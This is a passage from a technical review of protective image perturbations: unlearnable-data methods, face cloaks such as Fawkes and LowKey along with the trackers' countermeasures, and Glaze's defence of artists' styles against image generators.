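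According to *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), EntF-push moves an image's features away from the average of its own class, while EntF-pull moves them towards the average of the nearest other class. Both versions of EntF compute the change on an adversarially trained network.

Even the pushing version needs labels, because the owner can't compute a class average without knowing which images belong to the class. This explains an apparent inconsistency in the 2026 survey. Although its text describes pushing as potentially label-free, its table lists two other pushing methods, 14A and Deep Hiding, as label-free but not EntF-push. An owner who wants to avoid labels should therefore look for a method that pushes each image away from its own original position rather than from a class average.

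EntF-push also shows the limits of the averaging argument. Pictures start on different sides of their class average, so pushing them outwards spreads the class in many directions and may leave the average almost unchanged. The classes can still overlap, which makes the images less useful for learning the boundaries between classes. A push can therefore lower a classifier's overall accuracy even if it wouldn't hide one person from a model that averages.

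In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) later tested EntF and their own method, MI-UE, at several strengths of adversarial training. The table gives the trained network's accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The altered training images stay within 8 levels of the originals.

| Trainer's adversarial budget | Clean training images | EntF | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
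| 8 levels | 85.1% | 75.7% | 70.6% |
| 6 levels | 87.5% | 76.8% | 45.6% |
| 4 levels | 89.8% | 78.0% | 31.8% |
| 2 levels | 92.0% | 81.4% | 17.4% |
| None (ordinary training) | 94.5% | 92.0% | 10.0% |

The researchers' own figures don't support their claim that EntF is ineffective at small budgets. EntF lowers accuracy by 9 to 12 points at every budget when training is adversarial, and by 2.5 points when training is ordinary. This is probably because EntF disturbs the features that adversarially trained networks depend on, while an ordinary network can still use many fainter patterns that EntF doesn't change. Wen's team suggests a hybrid for owners who don't know which kind of training to expect.

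These figures are not enough to tell whether pulling works better than pushing, because the 13.31 points are the main result for the strategy as a whole and the later comparison has only one entry for EntF. They do show that an owner's choice between the two may matter less than which network she uses to compute the change.

### Pushing without labels

Face search is a natural use for pushing, because a service that matches a new photograph against stored ones may not average anything. *LowKey* (2021) presents a tool that alters photographs before their owner uploads them to social media, moving their features away from the original ones without a target person. Its developers found it highly effective against commercial face recognition services whose inner workings they could not see. They warn that it does not protect users every time and that a system built to resist it might get around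 it. They also suspect that fooling the best recognition systems may require visible changes. LowKey is therefore good evidence that protection does not require a target, although its effect depends partly on changing the picture more noticeably.

For general images, the clearest figures concern 14A, the pushing method that the survey describes as label-free. It uses a generator, a network that produces the change for any picture in one pass, trained to maximise the distance between the semantic features of the original and altered images. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 14A with other methods on CIFAR-10. A ResNet-18 trained from random weights reached 41% accuracy with 14A, 16% with error-minimising noise and 14% with a fixed pattern, where chance is 10%.

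The ranking changed when the trainer started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and retrained all its layers, a common way to build a classifier. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, 14A reduced accuracy from 56% to 34%, while error-minimising noise had almost no effect. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, 14A was the weakest of the six earlier methods, leaving accuracy at 81% out of a possible 91%. Working without labels therefore helps in some settings and hurts in others. Neither effect is necessarily due to pushing alone, because 14A also differs from the other methods in using CLIP, a large model trained on pictures and captions.

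### Clusters instead of class labels

An owner who wants a consistent pull but has no labels can cluster the pictures into groups. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) considers the case in which the trainer uses labels that the owner did not expect, and its experiments show that protections designed around one set of labels then fail. The features that a network learns from images protected this way vary much less than usual in certain directions, and some classes shrink into small clumps. The paper suggests that the changes made to the images overfit to the labels.

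An alternative is to use the clusters that arise naturally in feature space. Pictures of dogs on beaches may form one group and pictures of city streets another, even without labels. The owner moves the features of each group towards the centre of a wrong cluster. This coordinates the changes as a common target would, because similar pictures move towards the same centre. The owner needs no labels and no outside picture.

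Zhang's team classify the method as error-minimising noise, but its objective, a small distance to a chosen point in feature space, is much closer to collision. The method shows that collision does not inherently depend on labels. Without them, the owner needs another way to group the pictures, and can use an extractor to cluster them. However, a trainer may choose labels that don't match the clusters. If the trainer sorts dog pictures by breed but the owner's extractor put them all in one cluster, the change no longer moves different breeds toward different points in feature space.

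### Which class to imitate

Fawkes has Alice imitate somebody very different from herself, whereas EntF-pull uses the nearest other class as its target. The difference probably comes from how far a change to the image can move its features. On an ordinary face extractor, an invisible change can move them a long way. On an adversarially trained network, such a change moves them less, so a distant class may be out of reach and the owner does better to blur the boundary with a neighbouring one.

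Li, Xu and their co-authors propose BAIT, a method that tries near and distant classes as targets in turn. It is designed to protect images from trainers who start from a pretrained network, because many protections fail against such networks. When the researchers replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with randomly initialized ones, a few at a time, the protection grew stronger with each replacement. A pretrained network already connects the content of a picture with useful features, so it is less likely to rely on added noise.

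BAIT gives each class its own noise and computes it in two alternating steps:

1. Add to each picture the noise for its own class, and train a pretrained surrogate on the result with the correct labels.
2. Add the noise for class j to pictures of another class i, and adjust the noise until the surrogate answers j.

For example, the second step adds "frog" noise to aeroplanes until the surrogate classifies them as frogs, so the noise must outweigh what the picture shows. The frogs in the finished training set carry both frog noise and the label "frog", so a network can learn to rely on the noise and ignore the frog. BAIT is not feature collision, because it does not minimise a distance between feature vectors, but it also requires choosing a wrong class to aim for.

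The search begins with the class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, continues with random classes, and ends with the class that scores lowest. The table shows the accuracy of an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 after training on the protected images:

| Wrong classes used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most easily confused | 23.7% | 35.8% | 21.8% |
| The same, then random | 20.6% | 23.9% | 16.6% |
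| The same two, then most dissimilar | 14.4% | 20.8% | 14.4% |

Aiming at more varied classes clearly helps. The figures don't show that dissimilar classes are best, because each row adds a stage to the previous one and no row uses dissimilar classes alone. In the main experiments, every stage ran for 20 or 30 passes through the data, so adding stages also lengthened the search, which may explain part of the improvement.

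MI-UE avoids the choice altogether. It pulls each image towards other images of its own class and away from all the rest. For image j, the main part of the objective is

log(1 + Σ exp(s(j, k)/τ) over other classes ÷ Σ exp(s(j, k)/τ) over the same class)

where s(j, k) is the similarity between the feature vectors of images j and k, and τ controls how strongly the closest pairs count. If τ is 0.5 and image j has a similarity of 0.5 to one image of its own class and one of another, the value is log 2, or 0.69. If the similarities change to 0.9 and 0.1, it falls to 0.18. The owner lowers this value for all images while repeatedly retraining a surrogate on the altered set.

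Neater classes make the images harder to learn from because the neatness comes from added patterns that make the images in each class similar. A network can tell the classes apart by these patterns, which unaltered test images lack. Networks trained on the altered images scored 9.95% on CIFAR-10 and 1.17% on CIFAR-100, about the same as guessing. Without the similarity term, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 51.65%.

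Zhu, Miao and their colleagues explain the method through mutual information, which measures how much can be learned about the features of clean images from those of altered ones. They prove that if the features within each class roughly follow a normal distribution, mutual information has an upper limit that falls as those features become less spread out. The proof treats another term in the limit as constant, which is reasonable for a fixed way of altering images but less so for a search that keeps changing them. The theorem is therefore better read as motivation for the method than as a guarantee. In their measurements, protections that reduced mutual information more tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.78. There were exceptions, such as a fixed pattern that lowered mutual information more than an error-maximising method did but reduced accuracy less.

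The survey lists MI-UE under feature collision, although the images collide only with one another and the owner needs full class labels. It suits someone releasing a whole labelled dataset. Alice can't use it, because she has only one class and no control over the others. She may also not want its effect, because anyone who tests a classifier that scores no better than chance will notice the protection. Fawkes is designed to mislead a tracker rather than frustrate him, since he would realize that something was wrong with a person's photographs if his model visibly failed on her.

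### How much data to alter, and which models are misled

Most label-based protections assume that the owner alters the entire training set. In a CIFAR-10 example from *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a network reached 20.50% accuracy when trained only on protected images and 92.51% when an equal number of clean images was added. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes a common belief that as little as 20% clean data is enough to cancel such protections.

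Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16% accuracy, so the protected half added only 1.35 points. The protection no longer ruined the model, but the trainer still gained little from the protected pictures. Zhang, Sun and their co-authors want protected images to harm the model even when mixed with clean ones. Their method makes the classes overlap so that no classifier can fully separate them, and it brought accuracy down to 69.68%.

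The share that matters also depends on what the owner wants to protect. Alice's photographs may make up a thousandth of a tracker's collection, yet she can alter nearly every picture labelled "Alice". Of the clean pictures, only those of Alice help the model recognise her, and her friends, her employer or a newspaper may have published some. Shan and his co-authors therefore advise users to cloak most pictures of themselves and remove tags from the rest.

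Error-minimising noise and fixed patterns work best on deep classifiers trained from random weights. In tests by Zhu, Miao and their colleagues, a fixed pattern reduced a ResNet-18 to 17% accuracy, but a simple three-layer network reached 62% with or without it. Pretraining also weakens these protections. In a comparison by Li, Xu and their colleagues, a ResNet-18 that started from ImageNet weights reached 62% accuracy despite error-minimising noise and 54% despite a fixed pattern, compared with 84% on clean data.

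A trainer may want to use protected pictures for a task other than classification. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, applied error-minimising noise and two fixed patterns to Taskonomy, a dataset for several vision tasks. They found that the protected pictures still trained models well for tasks such as segmentation, which divides an image into regions. Qu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Cross-Task Unexploitable Examples*, found on the same dataset that three more recent methods, including CUDA, did not consistently lower performance across tasks. A pattern that reveals a class label doesn't help a network outline objects. Collision doesn't depend on the trainer's labels in this way, but these experiments don't show whether it works any better.

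The table compares what each approach requires. It leaves aside purification, which can weaken all four.

| | Collision (pulling) | Pushing | Error-minimising noise | Fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Rough category or a measured difference, and preferably a way to group the pictures | None if each image moves away from its own starting point; class labels for EntF-push | Class labels, preferably the trainer's own | Usually class labels, since each class gets its own pattern |
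| Target | A sufficiently different picture, or the centre of another class or cluster | None | None | None |
| Extractor | Yes, preferably similar to the trainer's | Yes, preferably similar to the trainer's | A surrogate classifier, trained along with the noise | None |
| Share of data to alter | Most pictures of the protected person or subject | Most pictures of the protected subject; nearly the whole set to lower overall accuracy | Nearly the whole training set | Nearly the whole training set |
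| Models misled | Recognition models with similar extractors, and some image generators | Face matching services; classifiers to a varying degree | Mainly deep classifiers trained from random weights | Mainly deep classifiers trained from random weights |

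## Protecting face photographs

How well a cloak protects Alice depends partly on how the recognition system matches faces. Wenger, Shan and colleagues (2021), in *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology*, a survey by the makers of Fawkes, explain that many operators of these systems buy or license a trained extractor instead of building one. They run it on photographs of known people and store the feature vectors with the names. To identify a new photograph, an operator can train a last layer on the stored vectors or look for the closest one. Fawkes is designed for the first method, and LowKey, the tool that pushes features away, is designed for the second.

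### From a stranger's photograph to a cloak

Shan and colleagues describe three steps. The program first chooses the stranger. It draws K people at random from a public collection of labelled faces and averages the feature vectors of each, which gives a centre Cₖ for person k. The target person is the k with the largest value of

minₓ Dist(Φ(x), Cₖ)

where x runs over Alice's photographs and Dist is the straight-line distance. For each candidate, only the photograph of Alice closest to that candidate counts. Suppose she has three photographs, at distances 9, 9 and 3 from Bob's centre and 6, 7 and 6 from Carl's. Bob is farther away on average, but one photograph is already close to him, so moving it towards him would change its features very little. The program compares 3 with 6 and picks Carl.

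In the second step, the program pairs each photograph x with a random photograph t of the stranger and solves

minimise over δ: Dist(Φ(x + δ), Φ(t)) + λ · max(DSSIM − ρ, 0)

DSSIM is a perceptual score that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures patch by patch, and is zero if they are identical. The search does not penalize changes within the budget ρ, which is 0.007, whereas the 2018 attack penalized every change. It runs for 1,000 rounds. Each photograph gets a different cloak, which makes it harder for a tracker to find a common pattern and subtract it.

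In the third step, Alice posts only the cloaked versions. Even if she removes her name from friends' pictures, a tracker might be able to restore it by comparing lists of friends.

Shan and colleagues found a cloak at 0.007 barely detectable, but their test pictures were 224 pixels wide. *Oriole* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applied the same limit to 54 photographs of at least three million pixels. The cloaks were plainly visible, and one boy's cloaked face had wrinkles, shadows and purple spots. With large photographs, it is therefore safer to look at the result before relying on the score.

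### Why the stranger can be missing from the tracker's model

In the earlier example with two numbers per feature vector, Alice's real photographs were at (4, 0) and pulling moved them to (−4, 0). Suppose the tracker's model includes Diana, whose photographs are at (1, 4), but not the stranger whom Alice imitated. A new, unaltered photograph of Alice is 8 units from the position the model learned for her and √(3² + 4²) = 5 units from Diana's, so the model identifies her as Diana.

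The protection works only if someone other than Alice is closer than 8 units. If the model's only other person were at (4, −9), 9 units away, it would still recognise Alice. A model that covers more people is more likely to include someone close enough. Shan's team tested this with models of 2 to 10 people from PubFig, a collection of photographs of public figures. Protection was 68% with two people and over 99% with more than six. The cloak is therefore better suited to defeating a tracker who wants to recognise thousands of strangers than an office door system with three employees.

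The number of people matters less if the system reports no match when the closest stored vector is farther away than a threshold. A threshold of 6 units would protect Alice in this example even if she were the only person in the database.

### The 2020 tests

Shan and his co-authors trained four face extractors, one for each pairing of two network designs and two large face datasets. In most tests, the tracker froze an extractor and trained a new last layer on photographs of public figures, including cloaked photographs of the protected person. When Alice and the tracker used the same extractor, protection reached 100% at any DSSIM limit above 0.005.

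When Alice and the tracker used different extractors, ordinary cloaks only slightly changed the features that the tracker's network computed. The team therefore trained Alice's extractor adversarially for ten more passes before computing the cloaks. This training makes a network respond less to faint patterns peculiar to its own weights, so the search has to find changes that also affect other networks. With these "robust" cloaks, protection was at least 95% in all 32 combinations of extractors and datasets. It was 100% when the tracker trained a network from scratch.

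The best-known result comes from tests on three commercial services. The team collected 82 photographs of one of its members, uploaded 50 as training pictures and tested the services on the other 32, which were uncloaked. The table shows the share of test photographs that each service failed to recognise.

| Service | No cloak | Ordinary cloak | Robust cloak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Azure Face | 0% | 100% | 100% |
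| Amazon Rekognition | 0% | 34% | 100% |
| Face++ | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The results for ordinary cloaks show how much protection depends on the surrogate. Fawkes wasn't designed for services like Amazon's, which compared photographs by similarity instead of training on them, but the robust cloaks worked there too. That test involved only one person, so it shows little about how protection varies from one face to another. These rates apply to the services and extractors of 2020 and are not estimates of how well a cloak works today.

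The paper had already reported that protection fell to 64% when the tracker's extractor had 20 passes of adversarial training and Alice's had only three. Raising the DSSIM limit above 0.01 restored protection to 100% but made the cloak more visible.

The team also studied how a tracker might notice cloaking. If he has both cloaked and unaltered photographs of Alice, her feature vectors form two groups that are unusually far apart for one person. Alice can avoid this by choosing a stranger at an average distance instead of the most dissimilar one. Protection was still 100% in that test, so the max-min rule may move photographs farther than necessary.

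### When unaltered photographs leak

Suppose a share u of the training photographs under Alice's name is unaltered and the tracker represents each person by an average. Her learned position is then

u · (4, 0) + (1 − u) · (−4, 0) = (8u − 4, 0)

A new photograph at (4, 0) is 8(1 − u) units from this position and still 5 from Diana. The model labels the photograph "Alice" again when 8(1 − u) is below 5, or u is above 0.375. If 18 of 50 training photographs are unaltered, the new photograph is 5.12 units from Alice's learned position, and the model labels it "Diana". If 19 are unaltered, the distance is 4.96 and the label is "Alice".

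A tracker who looks for the single closest photograph needs only one unaltered picture, rather than 19. One near (4, 0) is closer to the new photograph than any of Diana's photographs, so the other 49 make no difference.

Real classifiers fall between these two cases. In a test by Shan and colleagues with a trained last layer, protection dropped below 39% once more than 15% of Alice's training photographs were unaltered, well below the example's 37.5%. A trained layer can assign both regions to Alice, or rely on other features that her cloaked and unaltered photographs share, instead of averaging.

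The team proposes that Alice create a second identity by opening another account under a different name and filling it with pictures of someone else, such as a friend or an artificially generated face. She alters these pictures so that their features resemble those of her own unaltered photographs. In the example, the second identity is at (4, 0), so a new photograph of Alice is 0 units from it. The new photograph is still 4 units from "Alice", even if half of her own training photographs have leaked.

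When the second account held one altered picture for each photograph Alice had cloaked, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of her training photographs were unaltered. Using two pictures per cloaked photograph added 5.5 percentage points. When Alice didn't know which of four extractors the tracker used, and computed the pictures to work on all of them, protection averaged above 65% with the same share of unaltered photographs.

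The remedy assumes that the tracker also collects the second account and doesn't link it to Alice. It is also less convincing against a search for the closest photograph. A leaked picture of Alice and the altered pictures all lie near (4, 0), so the search result would depend on which one is closest.

### Better extractors arrive

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough criticism. By the time it appeared, people had downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times. The paper tested LowKey and two versions of Fawkes: the original release, 0.3, and a major update from April 2021, 1.0. According to Softpedia's *What's new in Fawkes 1.0* (2023), the update introduced newer extractors and chose among models at random when computing a cloak.

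The tests used over 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity cloaked all her training photographs, which made up 70% of her pictures, at the tool's strongest setting. The tracker ran a frozen extractor on everyone's training photographs and gave each new picture the name attached to the closest training photograph. The researchers repeated this with 20 randomly chosen celebrities and averaged the results. They also ordered seven extractors by when their components became publicly available. The table summarises how the tools did against them.

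| Extractor | Fawkes 0.3 | Fawkes 1.0 | LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace | Protects; the surrogate used for this version | Protects | Protects |
| FaceNet, VGG-Face, ArcFace | Fails | Protects | Protects |
| Celeb1M | Fails | 100% protection; the surrogate used for this version | Protects |
| MagFace (March 2021) | Fails | Fails | Protects |
| CLIP, retrained on faces | Fails | Fails | 16% protection |

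A tracker could therefore defeat Fawkes without knowing that it existed, by switching to a newer extractor such as MagFace, which appeared eight months after the first release of Fawkes. The CLIP result took more work, because retraining the model on faces made it accurate but removed most of its resistance to cloaks. The researchers got both accuracy and resistance by averaging the old and new weights, with 60% from the retrained model. The averaged model misidentified about 8% of ordinary photographs, so LowKey's 16% is only about 8 points of real protection.

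Upgrading the tool doesn't protect photographs already cloaked with an older version. When a celebrity had cloaked half of her pictures with version 0.3 and half with version 1.0, the Celeb1M extractor misidentified her only 6% of the time, although version 1.0 alone had given complete protection. The tracker needs only one usable photograph, and the older half contained many.

These results look hard to reconcile with the 95% that Shan's team reported across extractors. The way the tracker matches faces may explain part of the discrepancy. On the WebFace extractor, version 1.0 and LowKey gave at least 93% protection against a tracker who trained a linear last layer, but only 73 to 77% against one who looked for the closest photograph or retrained the whole network. Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors consider the closest-photograph method more typical of large systems, where the operator may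 not have a fixed list of names. But this difference of about 20 points is too small to explain why version 0.3 failed on every extractor except its own surrogate. Their comparison of matching methods didn't include version 0.3, so the cause remains unclear.

The researchers also tested whether newer networks generally resist older alterations. They altered ordinary photographs to fool four image classifiers available in 2015, which cut the classifiers' combined top-five accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right label is among the five best guesses, from 93% to 0%. On the same altered pictures, a network from December 2015 reached 36% and one from October 2020 reached 86%. Accuracy clearly rose over time, though unevenly, and the later networks were also somewhat better on unaltered pictures. Newer networks may still be vulnerable to fresh alterations computed against them, but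 Alice can't add these to a photograph she has already published.

### Trackers who adapt

A tracker who does know about Fawkes can download it instead of waiting, cloak photographs of people whose names he knows, and train his extractor to recognise those people in both cloaked and uncloaked photographs. Radiya-Dixit's team did this with photographs of 265 celebrities, using all three tools. They added a last layer to the WebFace extractor, trained the entire network for only 500 steps, and then discarded the layer.

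Before this training, the extractor misidentified 55 to 77% of the photographs of people who had cloaked their pictures, and 8% of everyone else's. Afterwards, it misidentified the cloaked users no more often than it did the average person, although none of them had been among the 265. The extractor also resisted the cloaks in a second collection, of 150 celebrities, that was not part of its training.

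The adaptive tracker is a more serious threat than the robust tracker in the Fawkes paper, against whom Alice kept 64% protection. The robust tracker had trained his network to resist small changes in general, including ones computed against the network itself. The adaptive tracker only has to resist the cloaks that a public tool produces, which is much easier. A tool that made different random choices for each user might prevent him from learning the pattern, but designing one is an open problem, and a newer extractor might still defeat it.

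Extra robustness could reduce accuracy on everyone else's photographs, which might discourage a tracker if few people use cloaks. The team avoided most of this loss by running MagFace first and using a robust extractor only when MagFace's confidence was low. Fewer than 2% of ordinary photographs needed the second extractor. The combined system was at least as accurate as MagFace on ordinary photographs and still recognised most cloaked users.

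Trackers can also detect cloaks. The researchers trained a small network on cloaked and ordinary photographs of 25 people and tested it on 20 others. It detected 99.8% of the photographs cloaked by Fawkes at its strongest setting, and 99.8% of the photographs it flagged were cloaked. A detector trained only on Fawkes found LowKey's cloaks equally well, but one trained on LowKey missed more than half of the Fawkes cloaks. With a detector, the tracker can discard the cloaked pictures of Alice and keep any unaltered ones. The cloaks might even draw attention to her, for instance from police interested in people who try to avoid recognition.

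The simplest countermeasure is for the tracker to use only photographs posted before the first cloaking tools came out, which requires no new extractor. People remain recognisable for many years, so anyone with labelled pictures online from before July 2020 gains little from cloaking new ones. Radiya-Dixit and her co-authors found that a single unaltered photograph greatly reduced protection, as expected from the closest-photograph calculation.

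The tests favored the tracker in some ways, because the photographs came from a tidy collection, only one person at a time used cloaks, and all the faces were already aligned. The scoring favored Alice, who counted as protected if the first answer was wrong, even though police might look through 50 candidates. The experiments strongly support the narrower conclusion that Fawkes and LowKey don't reliably protect photographs against trackers who update or adapt. The broader claim, that no poisoning method can ever protect faces, rests on the argument that a published cloak must withstand every future extractor. The researchers conclude that people need laws against this use of face recognition, and they worry that cautious people who trust tools like Fawkes will post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

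That worry has some basis. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* demonstrates Fawkes on Windows 11, which Microsoft released several months after this criticism first appeared.

### Cloaking the tracker's own photograph

In Oriole, the system that Chen and his co-authors built against Fawkes, the tracker cloaks photographs too. It starts with some unaltered photographs of Alice and makes 20 cloaked versions of each, using a different stranger as the target each time. It then trains the model on all of them under the name "Alice". The model learns to apply her name to many regions of feature space, including those where Fawkes is likely to move her pictures. The tracker also runs Fawkes on each new photograph before classifying it. The cloak moves the photograph's features into one of those regions, and the model labels it "Alice".

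The table gives the share of test photographs that the tracker identified correctly:

| Training collection and network | No cloaks | Fawkes | Fawkes with Oriole |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, Inception-ResNet | 97.6% | 12.0% | 87.5% |
| VGGFace2, DenseNet | 96.4% | 11.7% | 71.4% |
| WebFace, Inception-ResNet | 97.3% | 11.1% | 76.3% |
| WebFace, DenseNet | 98.2% | 21.4% | 75.3% |

A second identity doesn't help Alice here, because it occupies the same region of feature space as her unaltered photographs, and the tracker moves each new picture out of that region before classifying it.

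The practical threat is smaller than these figures suggest. In the main test, the tracker had 50 unaltered photographs of the protected person, which Chen and colleagues used only to make cloaked versions. A tracker could instead train on those photographs directly. In the team's check without cloaks, models trained on equally large shares of unaltered pictures recognised about 97% of test photographs. Oriole was also at least three times as accurate with all 50 leaked photographs as with only a tenth of them. The method is interesting mainly because it breaks an assumption behind Fawkes, that the tracker will classify new photographs without altering them first.

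### What the makers of Fawkes replied

The 2020 Fawkes paper describes the tool as a first step that is not future-proof. Ben Zhao, one of its authors, nevertheless told UChicago CS, his department's news service, that he expected countermeasures to be short-term and tools like Fawkes to keep a significant role in the long run.

Wenger and colleagues are more cautious in their survey, posted six months after the criticism first appeared. They concede that a tracker who keeps adapting may always, or eventually, defeat tools such as Fawkes, which corrupt stored feature vectors. They add that no existing tool of any kind gives strong protection against face recognition systems that keep improving.

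The authors still consider the approach promising if it can corrupt all of a person's photographs consistently. They suggest that online platforms cloak the photographs, because a platform also controls the pictures that friends upload. Platforms could coordinate the changes across many users, so that a search for Alice returns other people's altered photographs ahead of her own. This helps more with leaks than with new extractors, since a platform can't alter the copies that trackers have already collected.

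### Tests from 2026

Researchers have continued to develop face cloaks, mostly to stop two photographs from matching rather than to corrupt a trained classifier. The two goals overlap when the tracker looks for the closest stored photograph, because both then depend on the distance between a cloaked photograph and an unaltered one.

*Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) introduces FaceCloak, which makes three additions to a baseline method, and reports results averaged over six recognition models. With two of the additions, including one that concentrates the change on regions of the face, the first match was the wrong person in 86.6% of tests on photographs of ordinary people, and the right person was missing from the first five matches in 80.8%. The second figure is more useful if a person will look through the results. Both rates are well below the 100% reported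 in 2020, but the tasks and models differ, so the gap doesn't show that the newer cloaks are weaker.

In November 2026, *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) examined how researchers had evaluated 13 face protections published since 2021 and found a more basic problem. Deployed systems find the face, locate five landmarks on it, rotate and scale it to a standard position, and crop it. None of the evaluations that the team could read for methods published after 2021 followed this procedure. Most shrank the whole photograph to the size the network accepts, and the others cropped a box around the face without aligning it.

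The difference matters because a cloak consists of fine patterns tuned to one way of sampling the pixels. In the main test, shrinking the whole photograph reduced 256 pixels to 112. Alignment reduced only about 199 pixels to the same 112, so the face was 1.28 times larger and the network received a different mixture of neighbouring pixels. For some cloaks, a shift of half a pixel in the shrunken picture removed most of the effect. Cropping did little damage by comparison.

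The researchers scored the same cloaked files both ways, measuring protection as the share of cloaked photographs that a system no longer matches to the person's unaltered picture. The cloaks came from two methods, a standard attack that spreads small changes over the whole photograph and the team's own, which concentrates them on the face.

| | Standard attack | Changes concentrated on the face |
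|---|---|---|
| Four older extractors, whole photograph | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| The same, aligned face | 24.4% | 86.0% |
| Three newer extractors, whole photograph | 40.9% | 75.5% |
| The same, aligned face | 1.9% | 35.1% |

Two commercial services gave similar results. On Face++, a cloak that scored 72% in the usual laboratory test protected only 13.1% of photographs. On Amazon Rekognition, laboratory scores of 72% and 100% corresponded to protection rates of 8% and 18%. Parlayıcı and colleagues didn't re-run Fawkes, so its current protection rate on these services is unknown, but a high laboratory score clearly isn't enough to predict it.

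The team also found that ten of the 13 methods relied on the same four thresholds for deciding whether two faces match, all set for aligned faces. When applied to whole photographs, these thresholds accept 2.3 to 5.4% of pairs of different people as matches, instead of the intended 1%. This error makes protection look worse than it is when the goal is to avoid a match, which partly hides how much protection is lost to alignment. But it makes methods that imitate a particular other person look more successful than they are. When the team corrected the threshold for one such method, its success rate fell from 30.2% to 14.1%.

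Much of the protection lost to alignment can be kept by including the alignment step in the search for a cloak, so that the search finds patterns that survive alignment. On the newer extractors with aligned faces, this raised protection from 1.9% to 47.3% for the standard attack and from 35.1% to 83.9% for the concentrated one. LowKey had already computed its cloaks through an alignment step in 2021, but later methods left it out. The new tests don't include a tracker who trains his extractor on the improved cloaks, which is how Radiya-Dixit's team defeated LowKey.

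## Protecting an artist's style from image generators

An artwork is harder to cloak than a face. A face extractor can discard nearly everything about a photograph except whose face it shows, but an image generator must turn its internal numbers back into a picture, so those numbers must capture objects, layout, colours and brushwork. The same small change to the pixels therefore has to shift a much fuller description, even though only the part that reflects the artist's style needs to move.

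### How a generator learns from a picture

Most of the studies below use Stable Diffusion, an openly available generator. It is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). Such a model learns from a captioned picture in three steps:

1. An encoder compresses the picture x into a smaller grid of numbers, the latent z = Φ(x). In Stable Diffusion, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values and its latent has 16,384.
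2. The training program mixes the latent with random noise ε, giving zₜ = √aₜ · z + √(1 − aₜ) · ε. The number aₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases, so later steps contain more noise.
3. A second network, the denoiser, receives zₜ, t and the caption c, and predicts the noise. Training adjusts its weights θ to reduce the error ‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t, c)‖².

To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise a little at a time, guided by the user's prompt. A decoder then turns the finished latent into pixels.

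The denoiser learns about a picture only through the encoder's output, never directly from the pixels. Rombach and his co-authors trained the encoder and decoder once and reused them for many denoisers. People who adapt a finished generator usually leave the encoder unchanged too, as Liang and Wu (2023) note in *Mist*, probably because changing it would disturb the latents the denoiser was trained on. The encoder is therefore a frozen extractor, so a collision computed on it persists during training.

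Later work suggests that the encoder is also the easiest part to mislead. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) describes small experiments that altered latents directly, so the search could not exploit the encoder. Generators fine-tuned on those latents were barely disrupted. *Protective Perturbations against Unauthorized Data Usage in Diffusion-based Image Generation*, a survey by Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), reports a similar finding from another group, even with a larger perturbation budget.

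### Copying a style from a few works

A generator may already be able to imitate a famous painter's style from its original training data. To copy a less famous artist, a mimic (the Glaze paper's term for someone who imitates a style without permission) fine-tunes the generator on that artist's work. According to Shan and colleagues, 20 pieces can be enough, and fine-tuning took 18 minutes on average on an old consumer graphics card. Newer methods can work from a single picture.

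Peng and co-authors describe three common techniques for teaching an image generator a new subject or style. DreamBooth retrains the denoiser to associate the subject or style with a made-up word, such as "sks". LoRA keeps the original weights and trains small added layers, which takes less computation. Textual Inversion leaves the generator's weights unchanged and learns only a list of numbers to represent a new word.

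In their tests, Shan's team simulated a mimic who captioned the artist's pictures with a captioning program and added the artist's name, as in "mountain range by Vincent van Gogh". Because "mountain range" already describes the subject, the generator learns to associate the name with what the artist's pictures have in common, which is mostly the style. If the latents of those pictures all resemble those of a different style, the generator should associate the name with that style instead.

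### How Glaze computes a cloak

Glaze first chooses a target style from 1,119 candidates, gathered from a public art collection by artist and genre. It encodes a few pictures in each style and averages their latents to get a centre, then does the same for the artist's work. It ranks the candidates by their distance from the artist's centre and picks one at random between the 50th and 75th percentiles. This rules out styles so similar that a viewer might not notice the switch, such as Fauvism for an Impressionist. All the artist's works should get the same target style, so that the changes to them point in the same direction.

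Next, Glaze makes a copy of each work in the target style. Stable Diffusion can make this copy from the work and a prompt such as "an oil painting by Van Gogh". The copy, written Ω(x, T) for a work x and a target style T, shows roughly the same scene with different brushwork and colours. The artist doesn't publish this copy.

Finally, the program alters the original so that its latent approaches that of the copy:

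minimise over δ: ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(Ω(x, T))‖² + α · max(LPIPS − p, 0)

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) measures how different two pictures look by comparing their features in a separate, pretrained network. As in Fawkes, changes within the budget p incur no penalty, and α sets the penalty for exceeding it. With p at 0.05 and 500 rounds of search, processing one picture took 1.2 minutes on a GPU or 7.3 minutes on a CPU.

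### Why the target shows the same scene

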